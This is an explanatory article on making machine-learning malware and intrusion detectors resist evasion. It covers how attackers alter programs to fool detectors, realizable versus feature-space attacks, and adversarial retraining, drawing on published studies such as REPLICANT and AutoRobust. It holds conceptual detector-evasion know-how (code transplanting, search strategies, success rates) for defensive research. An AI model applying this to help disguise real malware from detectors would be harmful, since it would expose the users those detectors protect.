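# Malware and intrusion detection that resists evasion, and whether it requires the ability to generate attacks

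## How detectors are evaded, and what it means to model the attacker

Malware is software written to do harm, for example by encrypting files for ransom or stealing passwords. Intrusion detection means spotting an attacker at work, in network traffic or in the records a computer keeps of its own activity. Malware and intrusion detectors long relied on signatures, which are fixed patterns that analysts took from known attacks. Many detectors now use machine learning, in which an algorithm uses examples labelled malicious or benign to derive a rule for judging new ones. Such a rule can catch malware that no analyst has seen, but an attacker can often change a malicious program so that the rule classifies it as benign while the program still does its harm.

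Defenders can counter evasion in several ways, which differ in how much attack capability they require. Some require working evasive malware to train on, while others require less. This difference determines whether a filtered model, meaning a language model whose developers removed offensive cybersecurity material from its pretraining data, could help with the work.

### From program to verdict

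A learned detector classifies a program using only a list of numbers computed from it, called features. DREBIN, a much-studied research detector for Android apps, checks each app for many items, such as permissions, web addresses and code components, and records 1 for each item present and 0 for each absent. Windows detectors often use the file's size, its header data, the system functions it imports and statistics on its bytes; others feed the raw bytes to a neural network, which forms its own features. A network detector might count connections and bytes per minute. Static detectors compute features without running the program, while dynamic ones run it in a sealed environment (a sandbox) and record what it does.

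The detector then computes a score from the features and compares it with a threshold. In a linear detector like DREBIN, each feature has a weight learned in training, and the score is the sum of the weights of the features present.

A toy detector scores programs on five features. Mass file encryption has weight +3 and contact with a new domain has weight +2. The other three features are harmless and have weight −2 each: a common library, help files and an icon set. The detector flags any program whose weights add up to 2 or more.

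| Program | Features present | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware as written | encryption, new domain | 5 | flagged |
| The same malware with two additions | encryption, new domain, library, help files | 1 | missed |
| Backup program | encryption, library, help files | −1 | passes |

The negative weights help prevent false alarms. Backup programs also encrypt files in bulk, and on that feature alone this one would score 3 and set off an alarm. The negative weights clear it because it otherwise looks like a finished commercial product. Training picks up any regularity that separates the two classes, whether or not it is related to harm. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network detector whose training attacks mostly came from one region of the network. The model may learn the address range and little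 about attacks. An attacker can imitate or avoid a regularity like that with almost no effort.

### Why the threshold cannot just go down

Making the toy detector stricter does not prevent evasion. A threshold of 1 catches the altered malware, but the attacker can then add the icon set as well. This lowers the score to −1, the same as the backup program's, so no threshold can separate the two.

Real detectors reach this limit early because few of the items they examine are malicious. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of benign files. Among 10,000 benign files and 100 malicious ones, it raises 99 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Stefan Axelsson described this effect for intrusion detection in 2000, calling it the base-rate fallacy, and concluded that a useful detector needs a very low false alarm rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive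 Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that the field has not learned this lesson. Most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred, and only rare exceptions reached one in a thousand.

Whether a false alarm rate is low enough depends on how much the detector scans. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious Python packages in two settings. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, a false alarm rate of 0.1% meant 2.18 false alarms a day. A company that watched only the 584 packages its own products used could accept a rate of 10% and still see just 1.24 a day, a few minutes' work for an engineer. Mail providers' systems scan billions of emails per day, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes. For them, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million false alarms for every billion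 messages.

Lowering a detector's false alarm rate usually means missing more malware. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) tested a DREBIN detector at two thresholds. At the stricter one, it caught 66% of the malware and 93% of its alarms were correct; at the looser one, it caught 84% and 85% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 43% of the test apps were malware and that the looser threshold raised the false alarm rate from roughly 4% to roughly 12%. At that higher rate, the detector would overwhelm its users with false alarms if only one app in a hundred were malicious. The false alarm rate varied even more for a detector of program behaviour in *Whetstones* (2026), which flagged 26.89% of benign activity at the lowest threshold tried and 0.37% at the highest.

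A fixed threshold can also produce more false alarms over time than the defender intended. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a Windows detector on three months of files, set its threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and tested it on the following months. In two of those months, the rate was 0.35% and 0.62%. If one new file in 1,000 is malicious, as the paper assumes for a company's machines, false alarms rise from about one per malicious file to about six in the worse month. Similarly, Arp and colleagues note that in intrusion detection, a threshold that looks right on test data is hard to reproduce on real traffic, which is far more varied.

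At these rates, a defender who wants to stop evasion has little room for more false alarms. Any hardening that makes benign programs look more suspicious has to stop enough evasion to justify the false alarms it adds.

### Evasion and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes a malicious input, after the detector is trained, so that the detector classifies it as benign but it still does its harm. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the attacker two goals in turning a malicious file *e* into a file *e′*: the detector must mislabel *e′*, and *e′* must keep the malicious function of *e*.

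A detector's performance on unaltered samples (its clean performance) is a poor guide to how well it resists evasion. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data and then attacked them with changes of increasing size. Two of the models scored 0.99 out of 1 on unaltered files. On the benchmark's measure of robustness, which also runs from 0 to 1, the one with hand-designed features scored 0.80, while the other, a neural network called MalConv that reads raw bytes, scored 0.18. Reading raw bytes does not by itself explain the low score, since another network that reads them scored 0.79. The robustness scores come from a fixed set of attacks with at most 500 queries each, so a determined attacker might well push the better scores down.

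An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defense and designs the attack against it. Tong and colleagues model this as a game in which the defender first chooses a detector and the attacker then responds to that particular detector. Because the attacker moves second, a detector can do very well against last year's attacks, which weren't designed to evade it, and then fail badly against attacks that are.

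Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists four things an attacker may know: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm, and the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all four. A black-box attacker has only the detector's answers to queries, and perhaps a rough idea of what kind of features it uses. Those answers may be only verdicts, or they may include scores, which let the attacker tell whether a change helped a little even when the verdict stayed the same.

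Keeping a detector's workings secret gives the defender limited protection. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) built an attack generator that has access only to the target's verdicts. It learns on a substitute detector trained on different data, then applies what it has learned to the target. Its mean attack success rate across seven Android detectors was 78.8%. Defenders who test their own detectors usually assume a white-box attacker anyway, because they have full access themselves and a test without it would confuse how robust the detector is with how hard its weaknesses are to find from outside.

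### Feature lists that no program has

Researchers call the real objects (programs, documents, network traffic) the problem space, and the lists of numbers computed from them the feature space. Much of the theory of evasion comes from image recognition, where the features are computed from pixel values. An attacker can set any pixel to any permitted value and still have an image, so an attack worked out on those numbers can be applied directly to the image itself.

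With software, an attacker who finds feature values that fool the detector still has to find a program that has them. This is called the inverse mapping problem. Let *z* be a program, φ the procedure that extracts features, and *x* = φ(*z*) the resulting list. The attacker can look for an edit δ such that the detector classifies *x* + δ as benign, but then needs a program *z′* with φ(*z′*) = *x* + δ. There may be no such program, because many lists belong to no program. Even if there is one, the attacker can't recover it by inverting φ, because many different programs share a feature list, and φ has no gradient to show which change to the code would move the features in the wanted direction. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) describes the same obstacle for models that compare pieces of program code, where the attacker has to settle for a feasible program whose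 features are close to the desired list.

Tong and colleagues give an example from PDF files in which one feature records whether a certain object is present and another records the file size. An attacker who changes only the feature values can mark the object as present and reduce the file size at the same time. But in a real PDF, adding the object and changing nothing else makes the file bigger.

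In the toy detector, deleting the encryption feature and adding the icon set lowers the malware's score from 5 to 0. A program with the resulting features could exist, but it would no longer hold files for ransom. Such an edit is a feature-space attack, which is simulated by changing feature values, whether or not a real object could have them. A realizable attack produces a real object that keeps its malicious function.

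Changing a real program also adds features the attacker didn't intend. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the result as *x* + δ + η, where η is whatever the program needed to keep working. A simpler piece of malware that only encrypts might score 3. Adding the common library should lower its score to 1, below the threshold. But if the library checks for updates at a domain the computer has never contacted, that adds 2 and brings the score back to 3. Side effects can also help the attacker, and usually nobody can compute them in advance.

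The size of an edit is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, though robust learning methods commonly use it as one. Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which is a large edit but leaves the malware working, whereas removing a single script tag may disable it.

### Four conditions for a realizable attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that an attack on real objects has to meet.

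1. **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the change in practice. With programs this often means adding and never removing, since a new feature needs only some new code, while removing one may take out something the malware depends on.
2. **Preserved semantics.** The altered program must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so researchers either test both and compare the results or restrict themselves to changes that are safe by design.
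3. **Plausibility.** The result has to pass as a normal program when a person inspects it. Checking this is hard to automate and often takes human judges.
4. **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive the ordinary cleaning steps that come before the detector, such as the removal of code that never runs.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If a defender removes unused library code, the toy malware loses one of its two additions and goes from 1 back to 3. Pierazzi and colleagues fault an earlier Android attack because it declared extra items in the app's description file that a routine check for unused permissions could discard.

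The four conditions narrow the attacker's options, but they did not protect DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from benign apps into malicious ones, in such a way that the added code never runs, and produced an evasive version of every malicious app their tools could process. They had the same success against a hardened version of DREBIN, which spreads its weights evenly so that an attacker must change more features. In most cases the code injection still took less than 100 seconds per app. These were white-box attacks on detectors that only read the code, and the success rate excludes apps on which the transplanting software crashed. The finished apps were started on an emulator, which shows only that they were not broken; the claim that their malicious behaviour survived rests on the design of the change. Even with these limits, the result counts against the hardened detector,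 because its designers had measured its strength by the number of features an attacker must change, and having to change more of them did not prevent evasion.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a realizable attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the limits that the real constraints imply. The converse requires a strong extra assumption, which generally fails for software, that the attacker can produce any permitted change to the features exactly.

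The first result is the useful one for a defender. Suppose the attacker could add only one harmless feature to the toy malware. The lowest score they could reach would be 3, so no real program made within that limit would evade the detector, and the defender can know this without building one. But the argument doesn't cover attackers who can do something the defender left off the list of what attackers can do.

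### Three things "modeling the attacker" can mean

Nearly everyone who works on robust detection claims to model the attacker. The phrase covers three activities, and they ask for very different skills.

One way to model the attacker is to state which changes the attacker can make. For the toy detector, the statement might be that the attacker can add any of the three harmless features but can't remove either of the other two. McFadden and colleagues call the set of possible changes the capability set. Writing it down requires knowing file formats and what malware needs to work, but doesn't produce an attack.

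Another is to search the possible changes for one that evades detection. McFadden and colleagues call the rule that guides the search the strategy. They complain that earlier work did not separate it from the capability set, so nobody could tell whether a new attack searched better or merely had more changes to choose from. The search is trivial in the toy example, where the three harmless features give eight combinations and the four with at least two of those features bring the score below 2. A real detector has thousands of features, and the changes interfere with one another, so the search uses learning algorithms. A defender can run the search on feature lists alone, which yields numbers, or make the changes to actual files and check that they still work, which yields evasive malware. Modifying the files is most of the work. In the experiments of Pierazzi and colleagues, it took nearly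 all the time, and the search took almost none.

The remaining activity is writing new malicious code. The two Android attacks described above do not do this, since they take their malicious part from existing samples and add only benign material. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) gives the example of a ransomware family that used to encrypt files directly and may move to doing so from inside another running program. The aim is the same, but the program behaves differently, and disguising the old version would never have produced the new one. A defender who wants to anticipate that sort of change has to think like a malware author. Rullo's own method trains a detector on synthetic feature lists that correspond to no real file, without writing new malicious code.

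There are three positions on what a defender needs to build a robust detector. The most demanding is that someone on the defending side must be able to produce working evasive malware and use it in adversarial training (training a detector on attacks generated against it as it learns) or in later rounds of retraining. A less demanding position is that a simulated attacker who only edits feature lists is enough, as long as the edits resemble what real attackers can do. The least demanding is that the defender needs only a correct description of the changes an attacker can make, and can then build a detector whose verdict those changes cannot alter. Such a detector sometimes comes with a certificate, which is a proof that none of those changes to a given sample will alter its verdict.

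## Training detectors on working evasive variants

The argument for giving defenders working evasive malware is that ordinary training data contains hardly any malware disguised to evade the detector being trained, since that detector did not exist when analysts collected the data. Attackers will make such malware once the detector is in use. The defender will obtain it only after some has evaded detection, so a defender who wants to train on it earlier has to make it.

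The examples also have to be ones that an attacker could build. Suppose the toy detector's defender trains on a feature-space attack that deletes the encryption feature from the malware and adds the library and the help files. The resulting feature list scores −2 and looks like those of many harmless programs. A detector that learned to call it malware would raise false alarms about all of those programs and catch no extra ransomware. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *How to Train your Antivirus* that a malware detector should train on every change an attacker can make to a real program, and on no others. They also note that researchers have broken most other defenses against evasion, and that adversarial training is the main one that has lasted.

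### The min-max objective

McFadden and colleagues write adversarial training as one optimization inside another. With θ standing for the detector's weights, the objective is:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) in *D* of [ max over *x′* in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x′*; θ), *y*) ]

*D* is the training data, and each pair (*x*, *y*) in it contains one sample's feature list and its correct label, malicious or benign. Δ(*x*) is the set of feature lists that an attacker could turn *x* into, and *x′* is one of them. The detector *f* classifies *x′* using the weights θ, and the loss *L* measures how wrong the result is. The loss is close to zero when the detector is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

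The inner maximization represents the attacker. For each malicious sample, it selects the version that the detector misjudges most badly. In the toy example, Δ(*x*) holds the eight combinations of harmless additions, and the worst for the defender is the combination of all three, which scores −1. The outer minimization represents the defender and searches for weights that keep the average loss on these worst cases low. Nobody disguises benign programs, so for them Δ(*x*) contains only *x* itself. Their loss still counts, which prevents training from producing a detector that labels everything malware.

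The dispute about realizable attacks is about what Δ(*x*) should contain. In image recognition, researchers usually let it contain every list of numbers within a small distance of *x*. Under the more demanding position for malware, Δ(*x*) should contain the feature lists of programs that an attacker could build and that still do harm.

Nobody can solve the objective exactly for a real detector, because the best attack changes whenever the weights do. Strict adversarial training runs a quick, approximate search for attacks at every training step. When a search takes minutes or hours, defenders usually finish training the detector, attack it, add the evasive samples to the training data and train again. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, call this adversarial retraining and complain that many malware studies stop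 there. Repeating the process comes closer to the objective, since each new batch of attacks targets the latest weights. Most experiments below use repeated retraining, though several papers call it adversarial training.

### The retraining loop

The loop runs as follows.

1. Train a detector on ordinary samples.
2. Run an attack generator on malicious samples from the training data, with this detector as the target.
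3. Keep the variants that evade it and label them as malware.
4. Add them to the training data, next to everything already there, and train the detector again.
5. Attack the new detector from scratch, and continue until the generator finds few new variants or the time runs out.

The toy detector gave the malware with the library and the help files a score of 1 and missed it. Suppose the defender adds that sample to the training data as malware, and retraining moves the weights of the library and the help files from −2 to −1. The sample now scores 3, and the detector catches it. The backup program scores 1 and still passes. But the icon set still has a weight of −2, so an attacker can bring the malware's score back down to 1 by adding it. A second round of retraining moves that weight to −1 too.

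| Program | Original score | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware with library and help files | 1, missed | 3, flagged | 3, flagged |
| Malware with library, help files and icon set | −1, missed | 1, missed | 2, flagged |
| Backup program | −1, passes | 1, passes | 1, passes |
| Cloud backup program | −1, passes | 1, passes | 2, flagged |

No combination of additions now gets this malware past the detector, but the detector also flags the harmless program in the last row. That program is a cloud backup tool that encrypts in bulk, contacts a new domain and has all three harmless features, so its feature list is the same as the fully disguised malware's. No choice of weights would let the detector flag the malware and pass the backup tool.

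One round of retraining can leave a real detector almost as weak as it was. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared no retraining, one round, and repeated rounds on three families of Windows malware. Each family had its own detector, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), and its own 500 samples, half of them benign. An existing generator, MAB-malware, produced the attacks. It learns by trial which types of change tend to help and, after a success, removes the changes it didn't need.

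Their formulation is a bilevel problem. The defender chooses θ to minimize the average loss on *x* + δ\*(θ), where δ\*(θ) is the change that serves the attacker best against exactly those weights. This is the min-max objective with the attacker's goal written separately, so that the two sides need not measure success in the same way. The loop approximates a solution by letting each side respond to the other's last move. These are the shares of malware that evaded each detector:

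| Malware family | No retraining | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of training had almost no effect for DCRat. The generator found 155 new evasive variants in each of three rounds before its success fell sharply. For Strab, it found 128, 118, 25, 99 and finally 1 in successive rounds. A defender who stopped after the third round because the count had dropped to 25 would have missed the 99 variants found in the fourth.

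The near-perfect final results are less reliable than the contrast between one round and several. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malicious samples per family, and with so few samples, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of several percent. The researchers also picked families on which the generator had done well, and telling one family from benign files is easier than detecting malware in general. Jurečková and colleagues describe the end state as an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its move. But they observed only that one generator ran out of successful changes, and a different one might not have.

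### What an attack generator is made of

An attack generator starts from existing malware samples, which defenders have in large numbers. It applies changes from a capability set, checks that the malware still works, and uses a strategy to choose which change to try next. It doesn't write new malicious code, and none of the generators in these experiments is a language model.

McFadden and colleagues built a generator called REPLICANT, whose capability set consists of gadgets, which are self-contained pieces of code that earlier researchers extracted from benign Android apps. Of these gadgets, 3,143 affect at least one DREBIN feature. To keep each variant working, the generator relies on the fact that gadgets only add code, and nobody runs each variant to confirm that it works. The generator also excludes gadgets whose code would conflict with something it has already added.

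REPLICANT learns its strategy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. At each step, it uses the app's current feature list to decide whether to submit the app to the detector or change it further. If it changes the app, a second decision picks the gadget. It loses one point for every added gadget and every failed submission, and gains 100 for an evasion. An attempt has at most 100 steps, so any evasion ends with a positive score, and a quicker one scores higher. Training consists of 50 updates of 500 attempts each on a substitute detector. The result is a policy, a general rule for choosing the next action from the app's current features.

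REPLICANT searches over feature lists instead of rebuilding the app at every step. The researchers computed each gadget's effect on the features in advance, so every list the search reaches corresponds to an app that somebody could build. This somewhat weakens the case that defenders must generate working malware. They need examples that correspond to working malware, but may not need the malware itself.

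To measure how much the learned strategy contributes, McFadden and colleagues ran a version that makes the same decisions at random. They tested all 1,764 pairings of substitute and target across seven detector types, three feature sets and two training periods, allowing 20 queries per sample. Random choice evaded the target 59.4% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the learned strategy. So an attacker with only the gadgets and the rules for combining them could achieve about three quarters of the learned attacker's success rate.

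The published attacks they ran for comparison did little better than random choice. APG, the greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, reached 65.2%, and two others reached 61.5% and 56.6%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages these attacks, which were designed to use the target's scores but here had only the substitute's. When the substitute was of the same type as the target and used the same features and training period, APG rose to 77.7% and the learned strategy to 96.6%, while random choice stayed at 62.6%. A good strategy therefore helps an attacker more when the substitute is an accurate copy of the target, and the defender has the target itself.

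The attacker's capability set also affects how often attacks succeed. In a smaller test on DREBIN features, the learned strategy succeeded 76.6% of the time with 662 possible changes and 95.5% with the full set. One of the older attacks fell from 51.8% to 34.7% with the full set because its search could not handle so many options. Extra capabilities help only an attacker who can find the useful ones, so a defender who tests with a weak search may mistake a change that the search failed to exploit for a harmless one.

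These percentages depend partly on choices unrelated to the attacker, such as how the dataset labels malware. The main dataset counts an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flag it. With a threshold of four, the figure for the learned strategy rose to 94.1% and the figure for random choice to 81.8%, which narrowed the gap from about 19 points to 12.

McFadden and colleagues took finished variants that had evaded the substitute and submitted them unchanged to the target. Of these, 43.3% evaded the target, compared with 78.8% when the policy worked on the target directly. A stored collection of evasive malware therefore becomes less effective when the detector changes, and a retraining loop changes the detector every round. This is perhaps the best argument that defenders need a generator and can't just share samples it has already produced.

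### Learned and greedy attackers as training partners

McFadden and colleagues then used their generator to harden detectors. This version of the attacker is white-box. After every change, it receives the detector's score and a reward proportional to any drop in that score. Each round trains a fresh attacker against the current detector and collects every evasive variant it produces, including the clumsy ones from early in its training. With a fixed amount of attacker training, the number of new variants collapsed after five rounds, so the researchers doubled that training every five rounds and continued to round 15.

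They ran the same 15 rounds with APG, which ranks gadgets by how much each lowers the detector's score and adds the most effective first. Then they let both attackers loose on both sets of hardened detectors. The attack success rates, averaged over seven detector types, were:

| Detectors hardened with | Learned attacker | APG |
|---|---|---|
| Variants from the learned attacker | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Variants from APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

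Detectors trained on the learned attacker's variants resisted APG better than detectors trained on APG's own variants. This rules out the simple explanation that each detector resists whatever it trained on. The difference was largest for the linear DREBIN detector, which APG still evaded 100% of the time after 15 rounds of training on APG's variants, but only 10.1% of the time after 15 rounds with the learned attacker.

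McFadden and colleagues attribute this to diversity. APG is deterministic and greedy, so in any one round it keeps returning to a small group of highly effective gadgets, and the detector learns to discount those. The learned attacker picks its actions partly at random during training, so it tries many combinations that a greedy search would never visit. The toy detector shows why this helps. Its attacker supplied one variant per round, and the defender needed two rounds. An attacker who tried combinations at random would soon have found all four that evade the original detector. Three of those include the icon set, so a single round of retraining could have lowered all three weights.

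The account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because replacing one attacker with another also changes how strong the attacks are and possibly how many variants each round yields. A cleaner test would train both sets of detectors on the same number of variants and vary only how much the variants differ from each other.

The advantage also varies by detector. For two of the neural-network detectors, the choice of training attacker made only a modest difference against the learned attacker (7.2% versus 12.1% for one, and 18.2% versus 25.7% for the other). The second remained weak against APG after either kind of training, at 51.2% and 46.6%. Bostani and colleagues find more generally that the type of model and the structure of its features strongly influence whether adversarial training works. They suggest that a linear model, which has little room to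 adapt, may lose what it learned from earlier attacks as it adjusts to new ones. That might help explain why training on APG did so little for the linear detector, though the good result with the learned attacker shows that adversarial training can help a linear model.

Hardening made the detectors worse at ordinary malware detection. McFadden and colleagues measure this with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month after training, average F1 fell from 80.4 to 74.8 with the learned attacker's variants and to 77.3 with APG's. Among individual detectors, the random forest lost 1.5 points, while SecSVM, a linear detector already designed to resist evasion, lost almost 18. F1 doesn't separate losses due to missed malware from losses due to false alarms.

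In all of these results, the attacker used the same gadgets the defender trained on. When the researchers gave the attacker new gadgets, its success rate rose again.

### Hardening a commercial antivirus model

The 2024 study by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues directly tested the all-and-only principle. An industrial partner gave them a machine-learning model that forms part of a widely used commercial antivirus. The model's input is a report of what a program did in a sandbox, not the program's code. The report lists behavior in 13 categories, including the files and registry keys the program touched, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up.

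The researchers collected 26,200 Windows programs, about two thirds of them malicious, ran each for 150 seconds without a network connection, and trained the model on the resulting reports. They then worked out which changes an attacker could make to a report by altering the program. An attacker can add entries in every category, since a program can always do something extra, and can replace entries in every category except system functions, where a substitution might break the malware. The researchers ruled out removing entries because that would require rewriting the source code.

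Their attack generator, AutoRobust, edits reports within these rules. At each step, it selects an action, a category to apply it to and a kind of text to insert, and it can target the entry that an explanation tool marks as most important to the verdict. One version could make up to 1,000 changes per report and another up to 2,000, although the reports average only about 1,000 entries. The researchers ran 15 rounds of attack and retraining. For the final measurement, they trained a new attacker from scratch against the hardened model, because the old attacker's variants would have resembled those the model had already learned.

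After hardening, the attack's success rate fell from 73.8% to 0% with the smaller budget and from 80.2% to 1.6% with the larger one. Before hardening, successful attacks often needed as few as ten changes. Accuracy on unaltered samples was 99.0% before hardening and 99.1% after.

The researchers also trained a model on gradient-based attacks, the standard method from image recognition. These attacks use the model's weights to calculate which small changes to its numerical inputs would most increase the loss, whether or not any program could produce those changes. Against AutoRobust's attacker, this model did hardly better than the one trained without these attacks, with attack success rates of 72.2% and 71.8%. In a second experiment, in which the model had to identify the malware family, the attack succeeded almost every time after gradient-based training, but at most 0.5% of the time after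 training on feasible edits.

The explanation tool gives some idea of what changed. The original model relied heavily on files, including specific file names, which an attacker can replace freely. Over successive rounds, files appeared less often among the decisive entries, while registry keys and system functions appeared more often. System functions are the only category in which the attacker could not replace any entries.

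It is less certain how well the result generalizes. All the malware came from three families, which the researchers chose because they misbehave even without a network connection, and the model could already separate them from benign programs almost perfectly. A detector facing thousands of families has a smaller margin for error. The comparison with gradient-based training also favors AutoRobust, because its model was tested against the same kind of attacker it had trained with.

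Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also state a theorem about their method. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for each evasion and 0 otherwise. If the best possible attacker with a given capability set earns 1 − *p* on average, then the model resists that capability set with probability *p*. This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to apply because reinforcement learning returns the best attacker it found, with no proof that a better one doesn't exist. An attack success rate of 0% therefore means that one well-trained attacker failed, which is good evidence of robustness but not proof.

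### Tests on altered program files

REPLICANT and AutoRobust train detectors on edited feature lists or reports. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) altered actual program files, which makes their study the closest match to the demanding position. Their Windows detector turns each file into an image and is updated monthly to keep up with new malware. They hardened it in two ways, using gradient-based attacks on the image and using files altered by MalGuise, a generator that makes small changes to the order in which a program's instructions run while preserving what the program does.

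MalGuise evaded the original detector 13% of the time. Gradient-based training gave no consistent protection, and at two of the three false alarm rates tested, most detectors trained this way did no better than the original or did worse. Training on altered files cut the evasion rate to 5% in one version and 3% in another. Gradient-based attacks still succeeded every time against these detectors. That may matter little in practice, because such an attack slightly changes every pixel of the image, and a program with nearly every byte altered would be unlikely to run.

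The generator initially evaded the image model only 13% of the time, which left limited room for improvement. The researchers suspect that the image model already smooths over small, scattered changes. The same generator evaded a different detector, which reads raw bytes, more than 90% of the time, so that detector would have been a harder test of the training method.

Bostani and colleagues qualify these comparisons. They systematically varied the data, features, models and training settings of Android detectors and found that training on realizable examples improves robustness only under some conditions, although it does help preserve clean performance. On this evidence, a defender can train on fully realistic attacks and still gain little robustness, as happened when the linear detector was trained on APG's attacks.

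### Cost and engineering effort

The usual objection to working variants is that they take too long to make. Li and colleagues report that each monthly update took 0.24 hours for the original detector and 0.76 hours when they altered only the current month's training malware and retrained on it. Altering the older malware as well raised the total to 18.4 hours, 77 times the original. Generating attacks on the old samples took 17.66 of those hours.

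The slower version lowered the attack success rate only from 5% to 3%, and it cut detection of unaltered malware by 32–44%, compared with at most 4% for the faster version. The 77-fold slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how long realistic training has to take. The faster version needed about half an hour of attack generation a month, though it trained on only 500 recent samples, not all of them malicious, and ran 30 processes in parallel.

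Detectors that watch programs run, by contrast, can be trained on edited reports of a program's behavior, without building the program. Each round of AutoRobust makes between 50,000 and 200,000 changes. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that 15 rounds would take about seven years on their equipment if every change meant building a new program and running it in the sandbox for 150 seconds. Editing the reports directly took 45 hours. They point out that this favors the defender, who needs only the report that a working program would produce, while an attacker has to deliver the program itself. The same shortcut let McFadden and colleagues run 8,400 rounds of retraining for a single paper.

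Editing a malware sample's behavior report directly avoids having to modify the program, but the editing rules must then ensure that a real program could produce the edited report. For example, if malware writes a file and then runs it, a rule that renames the file must change the name everywhere it appears in the report. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues checked their rules by modifying the sandbox's monitoring software to make the same substitutions in running malware, and then confirmed by hand that a few samples still behaved as before. Somebody has to write and check such rules for every kind of feature a detector uses. Bostani and colleagues limited their experiments to feature sets for which a realistic attack already existed, because building one for an arbitrary feature set is still an open problem.

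## Training detectors on simplified models of the attacker

In a feature-space attack, the defender edits a malicious sample's feature list until the detector classifies it as benign, then labels the result as malware and trains the detector on it. This avoids the work of building realistic changes for every kind of feature, and it produces nothing that could infect a computer.

There is a good argument that training on a simplified model of the attacker should be enough. A detector receives only feature lists, so a list has the same effect on training whether or not anyone could build a program to match it. The proof by Pierazzi and colleagues described earlier implies that a detector that withstood every edit within generous limits would also withstand every real attack within them, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A generator of working malware does not give this coverage, because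 it supplies only the variants that its own changes and search can reach.

Feature edits can also be very fast. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed both kinds of attack on three tasks. Realistic attacks took from 3.8 times as long per example in text classification to 22,650 times as long in Windows malware detection. There, a gradient-based attack took 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, a generator that alters programs and runs them in a sandbox, took 45.3 seconds. With the fast attack, a defender can generate new examples at every training step, as strict adversarial training requires.

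But no useful detector can resist every edit when the limits on edits are generous, because a large enough edit can give any malware the same feature list as a harmless program. Training teaches a detector to resist only the edits that the search finds and similar ones, so how well the method works depends on whether those edits resemble the ones real attackers make.

### Changing features within a budget

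To keep the attacker from simply copying a harmless program's list, the defender sets a budget. Writing ε for the largest edit allowed, the attack on a malicious list *x* looks for

max over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), malicious), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

This is the inner half of the min-max objective, with Δ(*x*) now containing every list within distance ε of *x*. When features are 0 or 1, the size of an edit is usually the number of features it changes. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android detectors that set limits of 25, 50 and 100 changed features, out of as many as 1.46 million, and ranked entrants by their results at the 100-feature limit.

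Most such attacks are gradient-based. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves the features a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back if it exceeds the budget, and repeats. JSMA uses gradients to find the most influential features and changes those. In tests by Bostani and colleagues, the detector misclassified PGD's feature lists with high confidence, which rose as the budget grew. It misclassified JSMA's lists with less confidence, and a bigger budget made little difference.

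Tong and colleagues charge the attacker a price instead of setting a fixed budget. Their attacker starts from a malicious list *x*ₘ and searches for the list *x* that minimizes

score(*x*) + λ × (squared distance between *x* and *x*ₘ)

For features that are 0 or 1, the squared distance is the number of features changed, so each change adds a penalty of λ. At λ = 0.005, the attacker makes any change that lowers the score by more than 0.005. The search tries one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change helps, then restarts from other points in case it stopped at a local optimum. It continues even after the score drops below the detector's threshold, as long as each change lowers the score by more than λ.

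Against the toy detector, this attacker would make every possible change, since each one lowers the score by at least 2. Removing encryption and the new domain and adding all three harmless features would take the malware's score from 5 to −6, but no ransomware has the resulting feature list.

### Ruling out impossible edits

Domain constraints rule out some of the impossible feature lists. A constraint can fix a feature that the attacker can't change, limit a feature to certain values, or link several features that depend on each other. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of network records that contain the number of bytes, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection. The number of bytes has to equal the product of the other two, so an attack that changes each number separately will break the rule.

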